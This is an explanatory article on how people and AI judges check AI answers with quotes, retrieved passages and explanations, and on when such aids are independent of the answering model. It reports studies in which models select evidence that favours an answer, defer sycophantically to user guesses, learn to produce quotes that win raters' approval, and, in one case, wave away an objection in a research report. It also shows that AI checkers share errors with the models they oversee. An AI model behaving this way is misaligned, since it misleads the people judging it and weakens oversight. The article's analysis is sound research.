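# Checking AI answers with aids made by the same model or by an independent source

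## How people use aids to check AI answers

People who ask an AI system a question often have to decide for themselves whether the answer is true. The person deciding is the *judge*, although in some experiments the judge is another model. An *aid* is anything the judge can use to check the answer, and many systems now provide one, such as a link to a source, a quoted sentence, an explanation or a list of possible flaws. The *answering model*, which gave the answer, often writes or selects the aid too, and the aid is then *self-produced*. A judge who trusts a self-produced quote relies on the same system for both the answer and the means of checking it. It is still unclear how much worse off that judge is than one who reads a quote from a separate search engine, model or person, partly because few experiments have changed who made the aid while keeping its form the same.

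Checking AI answers is slow and difficult even for people who know the field. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level experts checked claims in AI-written research reports. They got only 60.8% of the hidden test claims right, even though each had published at least one first-author paper in the area, each worked on the three reports they felt surest about, and full pay depended on passing the hidden tests. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts compared statements from AI-written health conclusions with the systematic review on the same question. They took about six minutes per statement and agreed 69% of the time on whether the review supported it. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts verified claims in AI news answers, and their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

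Ordinary judges have less knowledge and less time. Paid human judges are called *raters*. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 raters checked single sentences from Google's Gemini, with no help beyond their own online research. Recruiters had screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. They checked about 25 sentences an hour, and their individual verdicts matched the reference label 75% of the time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that many raters earn a fixed sum per item, which gives them a reason to hurry.

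Aids save time. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, timed 162 people as they judged facts that an AI system had extracted from popular science articles. A correct judgment took 45.8 seconds on average with the full article to search, 33.0 seconds with three retrieved paragraphs, and 25.4 seconds with a model's explanation.

A link, on the other hand, helps only people who follow it. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults, who clicked a source inside Google's AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. (Pew could match only the first three sources in each summary, so the true figure may be a little higher.) In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found references inside the answers of all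 nine chatbots they examined, then asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from each. Even with that instruction, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system, and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

Surveys suggest more frequent checking. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% use chatbots for news, so this is roughly four in nine of those users. However, these habits are self-reported, and chatbot users are a more engaged group than everyone who happens to see a Google summary.

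Where the evidence appears may also matter. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), participants could open the evidence documents with one click in the same window as an AI fact-checker's verdict, and they overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source of information. The experiment had no version with outside links, so it cannot show how much the placement contributed.

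### Kinds of aid and the steps behind them

Aids differ in how much work someone has done before the judge arrives.

| Aid | What the judge sees | Steps that someone else has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Raw source | A whole article, study or web page | Finding the document |
| Retrieved passage | The paragraphs that best match a query | Writing the query, ranking the passages |
| Selected quote | A sentence or two | Writing the query, ranking, choosing |
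| Explanation | Fresh prose on why the answer is right or wrong | Usually all of the above, then summarising and arguing |
| Critique | A statement of what is wrong with the answer | Looking for flaws, arguing against the answer |

Every step saves the judge some reading and gives someone else a say in what the judge never sees.

Ranking is the step that is easiest to hand to a machine with no stake in the matter. A *retriever* is a program that ranks passages by relevance to a query and has no answer of its own. The standard keyword method, BM25, comes from a search system that City University in London ran in the 1980s and 1990s, and it is still a common choice. It gives each passage a score by adding up a contribution from every word w in the query:

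score = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the length of the passage, and Lavg is the average passage length. The constant k is usually between 1.2 and 2, and b is usually 0.75. IDF(w) measures how rare the word is. If n of the N passages in the collection contain the word, it equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). In a collection of 1,000 passages, a word that occurs in five of them gets a weight of about 5.2, and a word that occurs in 900 gets about 0.1. Each further occurrence of a word within a passage adds less than the one before. With k at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1 and five occurrences multiply it by 1.77, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. The formula lowers the scores of long passages slightly, since they contain more words of every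 kind.

BM25 ignores word order and meaning, so its scores don't depend on which side a passage supports. A passage stating that a treatment works can score almost the same as one stating that it never works. But the scores depend heavily on the words chosen by whoever writes the query.

Different parties can write the search queries, rank the results and choose what to quote. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser, the answering model wrote the search queries and Microsoft's Bing ranked the pages. The answering model then picked extracts to quote and wrote an answer from them. The quotes users saw therefore depended on both Bing and the answering model.

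In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, BM25 ranked the article's paragraphs using a query made up of the AI's answer and the name of the field, such as "Location of the study". For a study that took place in Scotland, the researchers also prepared the false answer "Alberta, Canada" and searched for those words to find the paragraphs shown with it. The search results therefore depended on the answer being checked, even though the retriever had no answer of its own. Participants read that "a different AI" would check each answer, but one model, GPT-OSS 20B, had generated both the answers and the explanations.

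Jain and colleagues trained a fact-checking model that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotes, reasons about each claim, and then gives a verdict with a confidence score. Because these outputs are separate, the researchers could show raters either the search results and quotes alone or the full output. They told raters that the quotes were sure to be real text from the web page, but warned that the evidence "might still be untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". A program can confirm that a quote is verbatim, but it is much harder to confirm that the model didn't pass over a better one.

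Unlike the other aids, critiques look for reasons to reject the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques, and said the approach depends on the help being easier to judge than the answer. Their example is a bug in a program, which is easier to verify than to find. The assumption is plausible for bugs but shakier when a critique claims that a summary leaves out something important, since the judge may have to read the whole original to check.

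### Over-reliance

An aid can also do harm by causing *over-reliance*, which is accepting a wrong answer because of the aid. Warren and colleagues give the field's usual, broader definition, which is accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues worried that WebGPT could cause over-reliance because its citations made it look more authoritative, even though it made fewer false statements than its underlying model.

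Over-reliance is hard to measure because people accept false answers even without an aid, so a researcher needs to know what similar people would have done unaided. Jain and colleagues took the sentences on which their fact-checking model reached the wrong verdict and tested whether raters who had its help did worse on them than raters who had none. Their measure is a little wider than the definition above, because the model could also mislead a rater into rejecting a true sentence. They acknowledge that the measure has a weakness, since it counts a wrong verdict as a failure of the model even when the model found good quotes.

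Irons and colleagues instead measured how often people accepted the system's answers. They arranged for 30% of the answers to be wrong, so a judge who relied on the system to the right degree would accept about 70%. Neither the acceptance rate nor overall accuracy is enough to show whether people caught the errors. A judge who accepted everything would be 70% accurate but catch no errors, and a judge who accepted exactly 70% might still have accepted false answers and rejected true ones. The researchers therefore also scored people on the false answers alone, which is the score to look for in any study of aids.

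### From judgments to a training signal

When a user accepts a false answer, it mostly misleads that user, but a rater's mistake can affect other users too, because developers use raters' judgments to train the model. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Casper and colleagues describe in three steps: collecting judgments, fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the answering model against it.

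In the common version a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, which is a good deal easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. The reward model is a separate network, often a language model whose final layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. Developers train it until its numbers predict the raters' choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

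P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Developers then train the answering model to maximize its answers' scores, minus a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Without the penalty, the model may drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. The raters' judgments and the scores learned from them make up the *training signal*, which determines which outputs the model learns to produce more often.

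Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation train on the comparisons without a reward model. Some developers have an AI system compare the answers, and for tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must pass a test, they can reward the result itself. When people compare the answers, though, training still favours what they approve of, and it favours true answers only as far as the raters can recognise them.

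Nakano and colleagues gave raters quotes so that they wouldn't have to do their own research, and collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers, each with its own references. The reward model took the question, answer and references together as input. A persuasive quote could therefore raise the score, as a better answer could, and training a model to raise such a score can teach it which quotes raters find convincing.

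### An invented example

Suppose someone with a cold asks an AI assistant about a supplement, and the assistant answers that it shortens colds. Ten trials of the supplement exist, all of similar size and quality. Three found a benefit and seven found none, so together they do not support the answer. The person judging the answer has never heard of any of these trials. Two quotes appear under the answer. Both are accurate sentences from trial reports, and both report shorter colds.

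Any of these parties might have chosen the quotes:

- The assistant. It may have collected them before it wrote the answer, as WebGPT did, or searched for them afterwards to support an answer it had already given.
- A fresh copy of the assistant, meaning the same model in a new conversation. It has given no answer yet, but whatever training taught the assistant about the supplement, it taught the copy too.
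- Another company's model. Its training was different, though both companies may have used many of the same web pages, including the same enthusiastic articles about the supplement.
- A keyword retriever. Here a lot depends on the query. "Supplement shortens colds" favours reports that use the word "shortens", and puts a trial that found "no difference in symptom duration" further down the list. "Supplement colds trial" has much less of a tilt.
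- A librarian, who might go to a register of trials, find all ten and then have to pick two. If the request was for something showing that the supplement shortens colds, the librarian's choice may lean the same way as the retriever's.

The quotes would look the same on the screen in all five cases, but the cases differ in how easily the assistant's mistake about the supplement could have affected the choice of quotes. An aid is *independent* to the degree that the answering model's mistakes do not make the aid's mistakes more likely. Mixed cases are also possible. For example, the assistant could write the query, a retriever could rank the ten reports, and the assistant could choose the two it quotes. If the judge is a rater, the verdict on those two quotes becomes part of the assistant's training signal.

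## What it means for an aid to be independent of the answer

Any of five parties could have chosen the quotes about the cold supplement, and the assistant's mistake would have reached some of them more easily than others. Comparing them requires an exact definition of independence. An aid is fully independent of the answering model if, for someone who already knows the truth, learning whether and how the model went wrong would not change what they expect the aid to contain:

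P(aid | truth, answering model's error) = P(aid | truth)

P(x | y) means the probability of x given y. "Truth" is the correct answer to the question, which in the example is that the supplement does not shorten colds. "Answering model's error" covers whether the model got the question wrong and what caused the mistake, such as an enthusiastic article in its training data. "Aid" is the content the judge sees, and its description must not mention the assistant's answer. For example, the aid can be described as "two quotes reporting shorter colds" but not as "two quotes that agree with the assistant", because the second description would stop being true if the assistant changed its answer, even if the quotes stayed the same.

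Suppose none of 100 supplements works. An assistant wrongly recommends 20 of them, and another source supplies misleading quotes about 10. If the source is independent, about two of those 10 will be among the 20 the assistant recommended. If eight are, something connects the source's mistakes to the assistant's. The source is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it misleads the judge four times as often about the 20 wrong answers, where the judge most needs help.

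Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, explain why the formula has to include the truth. Two competent jurors usually agree because both respond to whether the defendant is guilty, and that agreement doesn't count against their independence. If their votes are still correlated after the formula takes the truth into account, something else must have affected them both. In their example, sunshine makes every juror lenient, so when one juror mistakenly votes to acquit, another is more likely to do the same. They prove that this kind of independence holds if the truth is the only common cause of the opinions and no opinion influences another, and they regard those conditions as quite special.

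An answer and an aid that address the same question always have at least one other common cause, the question itself, and some questions mislead nearly everyone. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of an anti-missile program from a single specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. On a million random tests, 23 of the programs succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict, and on some tests eight failed together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, against about 115 expected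 by chance, and many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Dietrich and Spiekermann also define a more forgiving kind of independence, which takes as given both the truth and everything else that influenced more than one opinion. Suppose a pregnancy test gives a false negative and a team of doctors relies on it. The doctors are all wrong, but they can still count as independent under this definition. That may be a fair way to judge the doctors, but it doesn't help the patient, who can't know that the test misled the doctors. The formula above counts shared difficulty as dependence, so almost any aid that sometimes errs will fall short of full independence.

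An aid can fall well short and still be useful. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked when a second expert's agreement gives a layperson more reason to believe the first. Applied to answers and aids, his condition is that a supporting aid counts for something if

P(aid supports the answer | answer is right) > P(aid supports the answer | answer is wrong)

where both sides take it as given that the model gave this answer. The left side divided by the right is the aid's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the support is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. A ratio of 1 tells the judge nothing. Goldman calls an expert with a ratio of 1 a "non-discriminating reflector", and such an expert need not copy the other one every time. Someone who agrees with the first expert 80% of the time, whether that expert is right or wrong, adds no evidence, and the same goes for someone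 who agrees 40% of the time.

Goldman describes two ways a second expert can do better. The second expert can reach the conclusion by a separate path, like another eyewitness to the same event. Or they can hear the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first expert missed, and agree only after answering them.

### How a mistake gets from the answer to the aid

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, describes four ways an AI reviewer can be independent. It can lack access to the conversation that produced the work, have no memory of earlier rounds of review, have no reason to defer to the author, or be a different model. Song warns that a different model may still have similar training data or make correlated errors. The independence of quotes and search results also depends on who wrote the query, where the sources came from and what training rewarded. An aid that is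 independent in one of these respects can still share the answer's mistakes because of another.

A model that picks quotes in the same conversation has its own answer and reasoning in front of it. Starting a new conversation removes that influence, but it may not remove the error. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this with six open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation and without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for each checker's general leniency and for how easily each model's errors fooled the others, the researchers found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. The models also solved the questions again without seeing their earlier answers. When the earlier answer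 was wrong, the new one repeated the error, or gave something compatible with it, 79% of the time. Hiding the conversation left much of the problem in place for these models, but they are fairly small and the visual task is hard, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest systems.

The remaining dependence comes largely from the model's *weights*, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds. Using a different model removes gaps and quirks specific to one set of weights, but not false beliefs that both models picked up from the web.

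It is less clear how much a judge gains by using another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Google models did. The two studies measured different things, since the first had models grade answers and the second had them pick the better of two responses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Shared training data could have caused these errors, but so could every judge's tendency to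 read the grading criteria too literally, and the data could not separate the two explanations.

A model's answer can also influence an aid through the search query, if the query contains that answer. Writing the query from the question alone keeps the answer from affecting how the results are ranked. The documents can still contain errors, though, and if the answering model then picks which results to quote, its mistake can again affect the aid.

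The answer and the aid may also rest on the same source. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that as jurors who share the same evidence are added, the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, rather than certainty. If an assistant takes a claim from a newspaper article and then quotes the article, the judge can use the quote to check whether the assistant read the article correctly, but not whether the article is right. A second article helps catch the newspaper's mistakes, unless both articles are based on the same press release.

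Finally, an aid can come to depend on the answer when the model is rewarded for winning the judge's approval. A model that has learned which quotes raters find convincing may produce support for whatever it has said, so the aid changes with the answer while the truth stays the same. Goldman gives a human parallel from a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because the companies chose to study more promising drugs. Developers can prevent this kind of dependence by taking the aid from a system that is never trained on the judge's decisions. That system may still share the answering model's misconceptions, and the answering model can still learn which of its answers the system tends to support.

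### Hard cases

Two questions help to sort out difficult cases: would the aid have been different if the model had given another answer, and should learning that the model was wrong lead someone to expect the aid to be misleading too? The answers can differ. For example, another company's model might write the same explanation whatever the assistant had said, but still be more likely to be wrong on the questions that the assistant gets wrong.

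How independent a fresh copy of the model is depends on the error. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers in different conversations. If an assistant wrongly calls a supplement effective in two conversations out of ten, a fresh copy will usually contradict the mistake. If it makes the mistake in all ten, a fresh copy will repeat it, and more copies won't help.

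Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what this means for systems that accept an answer only if several checks all approve it. Suppose that a proportion p of answers are right before any checking, that the checks never reject a right answer, and that the checker never catches a proportion s of the wrong ones. Then, however many checks an answer passes, the probability that it is right cannot rise above

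p / (p + (1 − p) × s)

If half the answers are right and the checker is blind to a fifth of the errors, at most 83% of the answers that pass will be right, however many times the check is repeated. Even without a complete blind spot, each further check helps less, because the errors that survive the early checks tend to be the ones that fool the checker. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are wrong and a single check catches 70% of the errors. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With a moderate correlation between checks, the figure is 95.3%.

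A model can catch some of the wrong answers it has approved if the check doesn't repeat the original problem. When a fresh attempt disagreed with an answer the model had approved, Jin and colleagues reduced the disagreement to the smallest visual difference that would settle it. A new copy of the model then looked for that difference in the image without seeing either answer. The gain was modest. The check caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had approved, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones.

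A keyword retriever whose query is the model's own answer is a dependent aid, because a different answer would have produced a different query. Irons and colleagues built their queries this way, but each search covered only one article, which limits the damage. A search for "Alberta, Canada" in an article about Scotland won't find a passage that places the study in Alberta, and the judge may notice that the results don't fit. The same query can be more misleading on the open web, where a search for almost any claim will turn up someone who agrees with it.

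A rival model trained on similar text is likely to catch a slip in arithmetic, but much less likely to catch a popular myth about colds. According to the philosopher Barnett, if an outsider could predict with certainty that two people would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is worth only as much as one person's. A judge can therefore ask, before opening the rival's explanation, how surprising it would be if the rival disagreed. If every model was probably trained on the same few articles about a question, agreement between two of them shouldn't count for much more than one model's answer.

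A search engine may rank AI-written pages at the top without any reference to the assistant's answer, so its ranking looks independent. But if people used the same assistant to write those pages, its mistake could be on all of them. In Goldman's example of a rumour, hearing the same story from a second, third and fourth person does not make it more credible if they all repeated it uncritically. Pages written by a different model have a milder version of the same problem. A page that someone drafted with AI and then checked against the trial register could be a good independent source, but a judge usually can't tell such a page from the rest. Older pages may not be independent either, since the assistant may have learned its mistake from them.

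If a human checker privately asks the same model and passes on whatever it says, the judge has one opinion and thinks there are two. This is easy to miss because a human name on a check suggests a separate mind. Goldman shows that a blind follower's agreement doesn't change the likelihood ratio. Coady's *When experts disagree* disputes his general principle that an opinion must be partly independent to add anything, and argues that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower does seem able to add a little. A checker who has tried several assistants on questions with known answers, and kept the best one, gives the judge some reason to think that assistant is reliable. But to catch a mistake the assistant has made this time, the checker would have to read the trials, or at least test the assistant's reasons.

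### Accuracy, faithfulness and honesty

Independence is easy to confuse with an aid's other good qualities, such as being informative or accurate. A coin toss is independent of an assistant's mistakes, but it gives no information about supplements. An encyclopedia may be right 99% of the time and still be a poor check on an answer that the assistant took from one of its wrong entries.

An explanation or citation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced the model in writing it. Their example is an assistant that says Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. If the assistant got the fact from the document, the citation is faithful. If it already had the fact from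 training and then looked for a document to match, the citation is *post-rationalised*, though it looks the same. A citation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong, because the document may be wrong.

Making an aid more faithful can make it less independent of the answer. A faithful account of a wrong answer depends heavily on the error, since it describes the error. That can make it very useful to a judge who can spot the bad step and misleading to one who can't. A post-rationalised citation may lead to an excellent trial that the model never used, and the trial is still just as good as evidence. A judge who wants to know whether the supplement works should care mostly about the trial, while one deciding whether to trust the assistant with the next question has more reason to care how it found its answer.

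*Honesty* concerns whether the person who provides the aid is trying to mislead. Honest people often share mistakes, and Goldman points out that interests can distort even an expert's sincere opinion. A dishonest aid can also be independent of the answer. For example, a supplement seller who knowingly quotes only the three favourable trials would do so whatever the assistant had said. The seller's selection is still useless as a check, because it would look the same whether or not the supplement worked. The definition of independence does not mention motives, so we can apply it to a model without deciding whether the model can be honest.

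### Whether only accuracy matters

A judge wants the right verdict, and an accurate aid that shares some of the model's blind spots will often serve better than a poor one that shares none. One could therefore object that independence is the wrong target. An aid that was always right would also satisfy the definition of independence automatically, because the answering model's mistakes could not affect it. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) makes a related point about AI reviewers that can replace another model's draft answer with their own. Once the team knows the correct answers and the answers each reviewer would release, it can count which reviewer does best, and the pattern of shared errors adds nothing to that count.

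An aid's accuracy can be measured across all questions or only on those the answering model got wrong. Judges need the second figure to catch mistakes, but they usually know only the overall one, if they know either. Independence justifies using the overall figure instead. In the example of the 100 supplements, both sources were 90% accurate overall, but on the assistant's wrong answers one was 90% accurate and the other 60%. Han likewise argues that developers should test a checker on the errors of the model it will check, because a checker that does very well on random errors may still miss that model's errors.

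Bui and Mai's own results show that overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a model reviews answers. Two models working alone each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. They then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were right. One reviewer raised the total to 813 and the other lowered it to 762. Shared errors don't explain most of this gap, since the two reviewers corrected similar numbers of wrong answers (93 and 98). The weaker reviewer did worse mainly because it overturned 122 correct answers, while the other overturned 66. Dependence is therefore only one reason overall accuracy can mislead, and a team should test reviewers on the actual job if it can.

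Most judges, such as someone reading one answer about one supplement, have no record of how the aid performs on the assistant's mistakes, and often can't build one. But they may know who wrote the query, which model picked the quotes and where the documents came from, and this can give them a rough idea of whether the assistant's mistake could have reached the aid. Choosing the most accurate model available doesn't guarantee independence. Hossain and colleagues found that the more accurate AI judges in their main test also shared more of their errors. Partial independence is still useful. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the programs' failures were far from independent, yet letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

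## How a model comes to pick evidence that favours its own answer

*Self-serving selection* means choosing evidence because it supports the answer already given, and it can happen without any intention to mislead. If the assistant in the cold-supplement example quotes two favourable trials and leaves out the seven that found no benefit, it may never have seen the seven, though a judge may suspect that it hid them. The assistant may put the answer it expects into its search query, so that the unfavourable trials don't come up. If they do come up, it may not open them, or it may open them and keep its answer anyway. It may also write the answer from memory and look for a source afterwards.

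What a model finds first can also steer the rest of its search, even if it started with no answer in mind. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, tested this with a public research agent, which searches repeatedly and then writes a cited report. They ran the agent in pairs on 36 claims. Both runs in a pair had the same documents and first query, but one search engine listed supporting documents first and the other listed opposing ones first. By the fourth search, 64% of the pairs were using different queries and 75% had chosen different sequences of documents. The researchers scored each document from −1 to 1 by which side it supported and how strongly. Changing the order moved the average score of the first two documents the agent read by 0.58. An agent could quote all of its documents accurately and still write a report that favours whichever side was listed first.

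Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, swapped the order of two search results that named different people as the answer to a question. Nine of ten models gave the wrong name more often when it came first than when it came second, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses to tell. When the researchers put all the evidence into the prompt and removed the search tool, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong name in the 58 runs where it opened the document with the right one, but gave it in roughly 40% of the 142 runs where it did not open that document.

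### Queries worded around the expected answer

Xiao and Yu then tested what happens when a model starts with a wrong guess. They gave each model 200 questions, such as who wrote a certain set of tables. Each question was about its own small fictional world, so nothing the models had learned in training could help. Each world had three first-hand records that named the correct author, three later records that named someone else, and about twenty other short documents. The model had eight actions in total, and could use each one to run a keyword search, which returned up to three documents, or to open one document in full.

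In one version, the model saw only the question. In the other, the user also named the wrong author as their guess, said they were not sure, and asked the model to check. The documents and the search tool stayed the same. The table shows results for nine models. The researchers excluded Claude Fable 5 because of its empty responses. "Counter-evidence" means a document that supports the correct answer, and each pair of figures gives the share of runs without the wrong guess and then with it.

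| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Search returned counter-evidence | Model opened counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% |
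| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models lost the most, and most of their loss began with the query. Adding the guess raised the share of queries containing the wrong author's name from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. Three documents named the wrong author and the tool returned three at a time, so a query with that name could return only those documents. The models may have been looking for agreement, or they may have repeated a name from the user's message. A keyword search favours documents containing the name in either case, so Xiao and Yu could not separate the two explanations, and the judge ends up with the same one-sided evidence.

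The three larger Claude models showed no detected loss. Opus 5 put the wrong name into more of its queries (29%, up from 16%), but it found the counter-evidence as often as before. The experiment can't show why these models didn't show a loss. Its documents are also only about 18 words long, so the figures may not apply to searches of the open web.

Better ranking can partly offset the effect of a loaded query. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) compared rerankers, models that reorder a retriever's first results, on 2,728 questions that contained a false assumption. A standard reranker had to return ten passages to include those correcting the assumption as often as a specially trained reranker did with five.

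A search is one way to test a guess, but some tests have little chance of proving a guess wrong. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, studied this with a game from the psychologist Peter Wason. In 1960, Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and they had to find it by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 will hear yes and keep the wrong guess. Proposing 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, but this yes shows that the guess is too narrow.

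Jhaveri and colleagues had language models play 80 such games with various hidden rules. They used eleven set-ups, counting the same model with and without a reasoning stage as two. The models wrote down their current guess before each test, so the researchers could check whether the test contradicted it. Depending on the set-up, 12% to 42% of the tests contradicted the guess. No user had suggested an answer, so the models were testing their own guesses one-sidedly.

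Set-ups with more contradicting tests found the rule more often, but other factors mattered too. Turning on the reasoning stage made the three Qwen3 models more successful, even though it also made their tests more one-sided. A test that fits a guess can also disprove it. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets the answer no. Such tests are less informative when the rule is broad, as most of the hidden rules in this experiment were.

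### Counter-evidence that the model finds but does not use

With the wrong guess, Qwen3-Next's searches still returned counter-evidence in 66% of runs, but the model opened any of it in only 25.5%. Someone reading its final answer could not tell whether the searches had returned no counter-evidence or the model had not opened it.

A model can also fail to open the right page for reasons unrelated to its answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected wrong answers that models gave without searching, then had two agents, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, search about 100,000 documents for the same questions. The agent's own earlier answer appeared in the conversation in only some runs. When the researchers put the page containing the correct answer at the top of the first results, Nemotron opened a decisive source in 46% of runs with its earlier answer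 present and 38% without it. For Qwen3.5 the figures were 36% and 40%. If the agents had been avoiding evidence against their answers, both should have opened the source less often when the earlier answer was present. They seem to have been poor at choosing pages in general, though with 25 or 26 questions per agent a moderate effect could have been missed.

Some models open the counter-evidence and give the wrong answer anyway. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, GLM-5 opened counter-evidence almost as often with the wrong guess as without it. In the runs where it did, it gave the wrong author 25% of the time with the guess and 1% without it. The figures were 18% and 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 45% and 23% for MiniMax. These percentages cover only the runs in which a model opened counter-evidence, so they show only roughly where the failure occurs.

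Pagadala and colleagues tested for the same failure without the search step, giving four open-weight models passages that contained the correct answer. When the same passages came with the model's own earlier wrong answer, stated with confidence, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points. The accuracy of the other three models (Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss) changed by two points or less. When the wrong answer came from a user who insisted on it and asked for confirmation, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss lost 12.6, though gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

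*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro that generated synthetic data, found that no model exceeded 85% accuracy on the data, and reported that it had refuted the hypothesis. In its discussion, the agent called it plausible that its data might be harder than real data. It then dismissed the idea for three reasons that did not address it, even though an earlier version of its data, with a stronger signal, had produced 100% accuracy. To a reader, a report that raises and answers an objection looks more careful than one that raises none. This is a single case out of 100 research tasks, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

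### Guesses that the model formed itself

In Xiao and Yu's main comparison, the wrong guess came from the user, and a model that adopts a user's guess is not necessarily favouring its own answer. It may treat the guess as evidence, or it may tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. Taking the user's guess into account is often sensible, and accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points when the guess was correct.

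The researchers also ran a version in which the user suggested nothing and the model stated its own hypothesis before searching. The effects were smaller and less consistent, with changes in accuracy between −6.0 and +9.5 points across the nine models. Only GLM-5's change, a gain, met the researchers' threshold for a detected effect. This weakens the strong claim that a model which has committed to an answer will then search for support for it. But the experiment was set in a fictional world, where a model's first hypothesis can only be a blind guess. It did not test beliefs that have some basis, such as an assistant's belief that a supplement works after it has learned so from enthusiastic articles.

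The wrong answers in the study by Pagadala and colleagues came from questions about real things, so they are closer to that case. When the agents searched for themselves, a reminder of an earlier wrong answer made them more likely to repeat it. Qwen3.5 repeated it on 10% of questions, up from 2%, and Nemotron on 21%, up from 3%. Yet Qwen3.5's overall accuracy fell only from 29% to 26%, and Nemotron's rose from 13% to 19%. On these hard questions, many of the repeated errors probably replaced other errors.

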